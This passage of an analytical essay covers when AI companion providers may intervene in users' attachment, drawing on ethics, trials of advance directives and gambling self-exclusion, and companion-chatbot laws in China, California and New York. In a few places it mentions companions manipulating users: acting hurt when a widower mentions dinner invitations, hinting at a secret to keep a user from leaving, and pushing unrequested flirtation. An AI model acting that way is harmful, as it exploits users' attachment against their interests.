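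Unless a user is at imminent risk, a provider should get their consent before telling anyone else about their attachment. It shouldn't argue that the user would have agreed if they had understood their situation. Grill warns that such hypothetical consent could excuse a wide range of interference whenever someone fails to foresee the consequences. A user's later gratitude isn't consent either, though it is some evidence that the provider judged them correctly.

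### Agreeing in advance

Users can avoid some of these problems through self-binding, which means agreeing in advance to limits or contacts that will apply even if they later object. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. By keeping him tied up, the sailors overruled what he wanted at that moment but followed his earlier instructions.

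Psychiatric advance directives, which patients write before a crisis, are the closest medical parallel. The evidence that they help is mixed. In a French trial of 394 people with serious mental illness (Tinland et al., 2022), peer workers helped half the participants write a directive. Over the next year, 27% of that group had a compulsory hospital admission, compared with 40% of the others. But an English trial of 569 people (Thornicroft et al., 2013) found almost no benefit from joint crisis plans, which are similar documents: 18% of people offered a plan had a compulsory admission, compared with 20% of the others. Some sites had not fully carried out the plans, which may explain why the trials' results differed.

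These trials tested whether planning ahead reduces coercion. They didn't test what happens when staff enforce a directive over the person's objections, and many directives don't allow this. Some evidence suggests patients would accept enforcement. In a survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, published by Tania Gergel and colleagues in 2021, 82% supported self-binding directives. Most supporters said this was because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Companion users rarely experience such a distinct change, so it is less obvious that their earlier wishes should override their current ones.

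Gambling self-exclusion resembles a limit on a companion app. Gamblers ask casinos or betting sites to turn them away for a fixed period. GAMSTOP, the scheme for licensed gambling websites in Great Britain, doesn't let people cancel before their chosen period ends. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people who had excluded themselves from Missouri casinos between four and ten years earlier. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems, but half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded. The researchers concluded that people had benefited more from enrolling than from enforcement of the ban.

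The study had no comparison group, and people who enrol are already trying to change, so some would have cut down anyway. But it suggests that a limit can help even if people can evade it. The student could open a different chatbot after midnight, but having to break her own rule might be enough to make her stop. A register that shut her out of every companion app would be more effective, but it would require a shared list of people with an unhealthy attachment, and she, unlike a gambler, might lose someone to talk to.

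### When the user changes their mind

Suppose the student has set a midnight limit, and at half past twelve she demands to be let back in. Feinberg gave people wide authority to bind their future selves, so the provider could hold her to the limit. Mill was more cautious: he held that people can't sell themselves into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up, and he doubted that any agreement should be irrevocable unless it concerned money.

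Both views are compatible with a short delay. The student chose the limit when she was calm because she expected to object at midnight, so her objection alone isn't a good reason to ignore the limit. But she may now have a reason she didn't foresee, such as news that her father is ill. Even if she doesn't, she should be able to change the limit for future nights.

A provider could offer a user an agreement that limits her use of the companion. A new limit would apply at once, while a request to relax one would take effect the next afternoon. She could have one emergency exception a week without explaining why. The agreement would end after a month unless she renewed it, and a locked screen would always show how to reach a crisis line. If her messages suggested that she was in danger, the companion would stay available whatever limits she had agreed to.

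Holding a user to a longer commitment requires stronger evidence that their earlier judgement was better. If someone asks to be excluded for a year but then objects calmly every day for two weeks, the provider can no longer attribute the objection to a passing urge. It should let them return, perhaps after a conversation with a person.

### Users who regard intervention as stigma

Many companion users would reject the idea that anyone needs to intervene. Users in the Reddit community described hostile messages, disapproving families and strangers who call them insane. One wrote, "I'm not lonely. I have a family, hobbies, social connections". A retired man said, "I can do whatever I damn well please." Others argued that harassing isolated people only isolates them further. An official message about unhealthy attachment could easily feel like more disapproval, particularly if it came from the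 companion.

Members also report benefits from their companions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to classify the posts and found that 25.4% described a clear net benefit to the person's life and 3.0% a clear net harm. Emotional dependency or addiction came up in 9.5%. These figures can't show how companion users in general are doing, because the researchers could collect only top-ranked posts, the community welcomes positive stories, and people who left disappointed were unlikely to post there. A second model's classifications of the same posts agreed only moderately with the first's.

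The objection from stigma is still a good one, because it doesn't depend on these percentages. A company insults a person when it treats their harmless relationship as a disorder. Nguyen and colleagues likewise warn that labelling behaviour as overreliance can impose assumptions about where people should find intimacy and support. A provider can reduce the insult by asking about sleep or failed attempts to stop, without implying that the relationship is unreal. It could also point people to other users. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest building on the advice experienced members already give each other.

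Users don't object to every kind of intervention. Some complained that a model had begun pushing them towards flirtation and sex they hadn't asked for. Few of them would feel stigmatised if the company stopped this.

### Why minors are different

Anyone who wants to interfere with an adult's choices usually has to justify it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that for children the burden of proof falls on those who resist paternalism. Children have less experience to help them judge risks, and a restriction now may leave them with more freedom later. Their parents can also consent on their behalf, within limits.

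Voluntariness can't fully explain why providers should treat minors and adults differently, because a thoughtful 17-year-old may choose more carefully than an impulsive 19-year-old. But a provider can barely tell how old its users are and can't measure their maturity, so it needs a fixed age cutoff, even though any cutoff will be wrong for some people. It can make the change at that age less abrupt by giving older teenagers more say over monitoring and limits than younger ones.

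Even if the bar for intervening is lower for teenagers, ending their access to a companion may cause grief without improving anything else. Telling parents can also harm a teenager who has been confiding about abuse at home or about being gay in a family that wouldn't accept it. Parents' authority exists for the child's benefit, so it doesn't entitle them to every secret. Before telling parents about signs of dependence, a provider should look for evidence that home is unsafe. If it does tell them, it could usually say that something deserves attention without showing them the conversation.

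### Back to the four users

The case for soft paternalism is strongest for the student, because she wants to stop at midnight and has repeatedly failed to. But since she already wants to stop, a provider probably doesn't need to overrule her and can offer her a limit that she controls. If she declines, it can ask again in a few weeks, but losing sleep isn't a good enough reason to lock an adult out.

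The widower, by contrast, may be doing what he wants. The provider can ask whether he is happy with his evenings and whether he would like help getting back in touch with friends. If he says he prefers the companion, overruling him would be hard paternalism, even if he has come to rely on it exclusively. The nightly talks may have partly shaped his preference, since *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that such support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose to receive it. But human friendships also change what people want. If the companion has been acting hurt whenever he mentions dinner invitations, the provider should stop this without asking him.

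Even if the housebound woman's lack of alternatives makes her choice less free, taking away the best one wouldn't make it freer. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists greater autonomy among the possible benefits of companions, and notes that even simple voice agents can assist people with limited mobility. The provider could offer to help her find a visiting scheme, and she could turn it down without losing anything. Because the provider has encouraged her to rely on the companion, it also owes her more notice than most users if it plans to change the companion.

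A user who writes fiction with a companion mainly needs protection from mistaken concern. He should be able to mark a conversation as fiction and exclude it from monitoring for dependence. The provider may still look for signs that he is in danger, as long as it has told him that it does this. If he spends six hours a day with the companion and starts missing deadlines, the provider has no grounds to infer from his characters' speeches that he is in despair, but it could ask whether he is spending more time than he intended.

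## What the law requires of providers

A provider that asked the writer about his hours would be doing so voluntarily, but the law requires some interventions. China, California and New York all require providers to respond when a user may be suicidal. Only China also requires them to respond to dependence itself, and the required response is mild.

### Who China's rules cover

Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes them as the country's first dedicated effort to regulate such services. The rules cover any service that offers the public in China continuous emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out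 Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they involve continuous emotional interaction.

That condition leaves it unclear whether the Measures cover general assistants. Someone who asks an assistant for recipes isn't using it as a companion, but someone who confides in the same assistant every night arguably is. The Measures are unlikely to cover services run from abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), which notes that they don't mention foreign providers, unlike China's earlier rules on generative AI.

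### What Chinese providers must detect and do

The Measures require different responses in different situations:

- Every user must learn that they are talking to an AI, and anyone who uses the service continuously for more than two hours must get a reminder to watch the time.
- If the provider discovers signs of overdependence or addiction, it must remind the user conspicuously, for example with a pop-up, that an AI is generating the replies.
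- If a user shows extreme emotions, the companion must promptly offer comfort and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user clearly indicates that they may kill or harm themselves, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The duty to contact someone goes further than anything in the Californian or New York laws. Providers must ask users for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register. But the Measures don't require the provider to seek the user's cooperation first, to establish that the danger is imminent, or to have a trained person confirm it. The 988 Lifeline expects all three before its counsellors override a caller's wishes. A Chinese provider could therefore comply by alerting a parent whose violence is the reason the user feels suicidal. The Measures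 also require providers to protect users' privacy, but don't specify how to do so when the alert discloses private information.

Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University, told Xinhua that AI systems could respond to general risks with supportive replies and alert designated contacts in more serious cases. This graded response has no step at which someone asks the user what is going on.

The two-hour reminder appears whether or not the user shows any sign of trouble. It repeats after every further two hours, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The student who chats until four in the morning would probably see it, and the housebound woman could see it several times a day. The widower, who talks for an hour each evening, would never see it, even if he had dropped all his friends for those conversations. A user could also avoid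 it by taking a short break, since the Measures don't define continuous use.

The rules on leaving are stronger. When a user asks to stop, by closing a window, speaking, or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by prolonging the interaction. A provider whose companion answers a goodbye by hinting at a secret would presumably break this rule. A provider that shuts down a service must give users advance notice where it can, but the Measures set no minimum notice period.

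Providers also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A separate ban covers companions that cater excessively to users and foster dependence, but translations differ on whether the companion must also damage the user's real relationships. Geopolitechs and City-Yuwa describe a service that does both. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or", which would make either one a violation. If both are required, a companion could induce any degree of dependence in a woman without friends and not break this particular ban, because she has no relationships to damage.

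### Minors in China

Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual relative or romantic partner. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must identify minors, switch them to a mode with time limits and reminders, and offer a way to appeal if the system gets someone's age wrong. Guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

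The ban covers virtual intimate relationships, whereas Character.AI's own restriction ended all open-ended chat for minors. A Chinese 15-year-old could still have a friendly AI tutor, and perhaps an AI friend, though the Measures don't specify whether a close friendship counts as a virtual intimate relationship.

Xinhua cites a 2025 survey to explain the concern. Of more than 8,500 Chinese minors surveyed, over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and didn't want to talk to real people. The survey doesn't show whether AI made them lose interest in talking to people or they were already lonely.

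### What happened to human takeover

The draft that China's internet regulator published on December 27, 2025 was much more demanding. Under Article 11, if a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, human operators had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

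The final text no longer requires a human operator to take over the conversation, but it kept the contact requirement. Geopolitechs lists the change among several rigid requirements that regulators relaxed, and neither the English nor the Japanese translation of the final Article 13 mentions human operators. Providers must still employ content management staff in proportion to their service, but those staff do not have to join the chat.

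In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published before the final version appeared, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called the takeover requirement "striking and logistically complicated". They also cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that suddenly bringing another person into a conversation the user believed was private could make a crisis worse. The final version kept the emergency-contact duty, although the same objection applies to an unexpected call from an emergency contact.

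Singer and Sheehan also criticised the draft's scope. It covered any chatbot that imitated human traits and interacted emotionally with people, which could describe nearly all chatbots, and it imposed extra duties on "emotional companionship services" without defining the term. The final version adds the word "continuous" and lists exemptions. The draft would also have required separate consent before a provider trained its models on any user's conversations, a rule Singer and Sheehan expected to hurt Chinese AI companies. The final version requires it only for sensitive personal information, though much of what people tell a companion is sensitive.

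Other changes matter more for dependence. The draft required providers to assess how dependent each user was and to take "necessary measures to intervene" in cases of addiction. The final Measures require them to be able to warn about overdependence and to show a notice when they discover it, so a provider that looks less carefully will have fewer notices to show. But the draft could have pushed companies to score every user's attachment and lock out the highest scorers.

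The draft also required providers to restrict or end the service for users who presented major safety risks. The equivalent article in the final text covers risks in the service itself, part of what Geopolitechs describes as a shift from high-risk users to high-risk products. Regulators also removed the draft's ban on imitating elderly users' relatives, so an elderly widower can now have a companion modelled on his late wife.

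### Companions removed before the deadline

Some large companies responded to the Measures by removing companions. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were pulling user-created characters from their apps before July 15. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on June 30, according to *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard). The companies were removing only chatbots with a persona, though headlines said they were removing their "agents". Maynard explains that Chinese firms use the same word for these chatbots and for software that carries out tasks.

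For a company whose main product is a general assistant, removing these characters is probably cheaper than detecting distress, verifying ages and contacting relatives. But removal takes companions away from both contented and dependent users, with only a few weeks' notice. A law meant to protect people from attachment can therefore cause sudden losses like those that upset Replika and Soulmate users. Nobody seems to have published a study of how the Chinese users fared.

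### California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, summarises what it requires:

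- The provider must maintain a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the provider must make clear that it isn't.
- If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and stop the chatbot telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.
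- From July 1, 2027, the provider must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters such as how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts.

Providers must also report how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it can rise when more users are in danger or when a more sensitive detector raises more false alarms. It also doesn't show whether anyone called the crisis line.

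Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. As Singer and Sheehan point out, this leaves companies free to choose how they reduce risks, since they know they may have to pay if something goes wrong. But a lawsuit under SB 243 can enforce only the duties in that law, and none of them concern an adult's dependence. To sue over a lost year of sleep, the student would need another legal theory, such as the product liability claims in lawsuits like Garcia's.

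### New York's companion law

New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on November 5, 2025. It applies to systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Providers must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either.

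New York also requires providers to tell every user that the companion isn't human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires the repeated reminders only for users the provider knows are minors. There is little evidence on whether reminders help.

New York's law has no special rules for minors, doesn't require annual reports and doesn't allow private lawsuits. The state attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a prolonged violation can cost far more than in China, where the largest fine under the Measures is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which most companies would fear much more than the fine.

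### Danger and dependence compared

| Law | When a user may be suicidal | When a user seems dependent | After long use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, final Measures | Offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Show a notice that the replies come from an AI | Reminder every two hours |
| China, 2025 draft (never in force) | Human takeover, plus the same contact | Assess dependence and intervene | Prompt to pause after two hours |
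| California | Refer to a crisis service | No duty | Reminder every three hours for known minors |
| New York | Refer to a crisis service | No duty | Reminder every three hours for everyone |

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison based on the Chinese draft, Xin Yanyan of Fudan University attributes the difference to how each country's law views users. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets people decide how close to get to it, with intervention only to prevent extremes such as suicide, while Chinese law assumes that users are vulnerable and that their attachments affect society. The final Measures narrow this gap for adults, since a dependent adult in China gets a notice but can keep using the companion.

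American lawmakers may have held back for political and legal reasons as well as philosophical ones. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* that existing law and bargaining with the industry limited the two states' ability to address emotional addiction and to protect all users instead of mainly minors. Before passing SB 243, legislators removed a provision that would have required providers to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot.

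### Other rules in America and Europe

Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that several other states have passed laws on disclosure and user safety. Washington State's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to addressing dependence. It forbids techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion, such as discouraging the minor from taking breaks. The ban covers all minors, so the provider doesn't need to work out which ones are dependent.

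Congress does not seem to have passed a law on AI companions as of December 2026, though in 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill to protect children from chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission can use its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it asked seven companies how they assess and limit harm to children.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Since February 2025, it has also banned manipulative techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. These bans might cover a companion designed to hook its users, but Geopolitechs seems to overstate the case by calling such a product clearly illegal. The manipulation has to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and the vulnerabilities listed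 are age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. The Act doesn't define loneliness as a social situation, though a court might interpret it that way.

### An older duty in British gambling

Britain has long required another industry, gambling, to look for customers its products are harming. The Gambling Commission, which licenses the companies, calls this duty "customer interaction". Most of the current rules for online gambling date from September 2022, and they have three parts.

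First, the company must identify customers at risk. It has to monitor every account from the day it opens and consider at least how much customers spend, how their spending changes, how long they play, how they behave, what they tell the company and whether they use tools such as deposit limits.

The company must then respond in proportion to the number and strength of the signs of harm. Mild signs call for a mild response, which the company must strengthen if it doesn't work. Serious cases may require strong action at once, including closing the customer's account. Strong signs must trigger an automatic response, but a person must then review each case, and the customer can contest the decision. The company must also stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm.

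Finally, the company must evaluate whether an interaction changed what the customer did and whether its whole approach works, for instance by running trials. It must also compare the number of interactions with the Commission's published rate of problem gambling. If a company has 500,000 customers and the rate for its type of gambling is 2%, it should expect at least 10,000 interactions. If it reports 500, it is probably missing problem gamblers. But 10,000 interactions could still reach mostly the wrong people. If the company's detector had a precision of 12%, only 1,200 of them would involve a problem gambler.

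### Whether the gambling duty works

The best evidence that such contact can work comes from Norway. Jakob Jonsson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned about 3,000 of the biggest spenders at Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling company, to receive a phone call about their losses, a letter, or nothing. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (what their bets would cost them on average) fell by 29% among those assigned a call, 15% among those sent a letter and 3% in the control group. Much of the difference remained a year later.

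This trial is stronger evidence than almost any on AI companions because it had a control group and measured what people did. It also suggests that a conversation with a person achieves more than a written message. But the trial measured gambling rather than well-being, and a state-owned company has less reason than a private one to protect its revenue from heavy gamblers. It also tested only one kind of contact, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of the British duty as a whole.

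British gambling enforcement shows that companies can neglect a legal duty. In 2023, William Hill's businesses agreed to pay £19.2 million over failures in customer protection and money-laundering controls. In one case, a new customer spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. Failures this obvious call for a regulator that inspects company records rather than a better definition of harm.

Some of the British approach would suit companion providers. The duty to evaluate is the most useful part, because it would have required testing whether the reminders mandated by Chinese and American lawmakers work. Human review of strong automatic action, and a right to contest it, would also help users flagged by mistake, such as a novelist whose characters set off a detector.

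Other parts of the gambling model fit companions less well. A gambler's losses directly measure one kind of harm, but hours with a companion do not. A regulator that rewarded providers for reducing hours would encourage them to drive away the housebound woman. Closing a gambling account usually spares the customer further losses, while closing a companion account takes away something the user may love. The comparison with a base rate would need a reliable estimate of how many companion users are overreliant, which nobody has.

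### What counts as dependence

None of the laws defines when attachment to a companion becomes dependence. China's Measures mention signs of "overdependence or addiction" without specifying them. One provider could treat anyone who chats for three hours a day as dependent, another could wait until a user says they have tried and failed to stop, and both could claim to comply.

Technical standards may eventually settle this. Singer and Sheehan describe how Chinese regulators often write general rules and leave a standards body to fill in the details, and that body had already asked for proposals in early 2026. One proposal, by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, defines emotional interaction as having at least two of three features: the system recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. This would help decide which chats the law covers,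 but not whether a user is dependent, because it describes the software's behaviour. In late July, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still calling for supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that the final Measures also leave key concepts and the position of the regulated companies unclear and rely on a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They propose distinguishing direct from indirect providers and adding mental state to the criteria for special protection. Adding mental state would cover a severely depressed 30-year-old whom age categories miss, but it would also require providers to judge their users' mental state, with the errors and loss of privacy that involves.

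A vague threshold matters less when the required response is as mild as a pop-up. Under the draft's broader duty to intervene, the same vagueness could have led to someone losing their companion. Under the final text, providers could satisfy the law with ineffective notices, since the Measures require them to assess their safeguards but not to show that users are better off.

*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) reports Xin's view that the limits of legitimate intervention by platforms still need to be defined, because providers have to balance protecting users against respecting their autonomy. The California and New York laws largely avoid that problem for adults. Apart from notices that the companion isn't human, they require a provider to intervene with an adult user only if suicide or self-harm comes up. Under California's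 SB 243, a provider that notices an adult user failing every night to log off may offer help or do nothing.

### Enforcement so far

Most known enforcement against companion providers has relied on older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly for inadequate age checks. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. Neither case required a regulator to define dependence.

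Shanghai's internet regulator said that a campaign against disorder in AI applications had removed more than 14,000 user-built chatbots that broke the rules, according to Maynard. The campaign covered many kinds of violation, so readers can't tell from the total how many of the chatbots fostered dependence. No regulator or court seems to have published a decision penalising a provider for failing to notice a dependent adult. In California, the first annual reports are due in July 2027 and will cover only suicide prevention.
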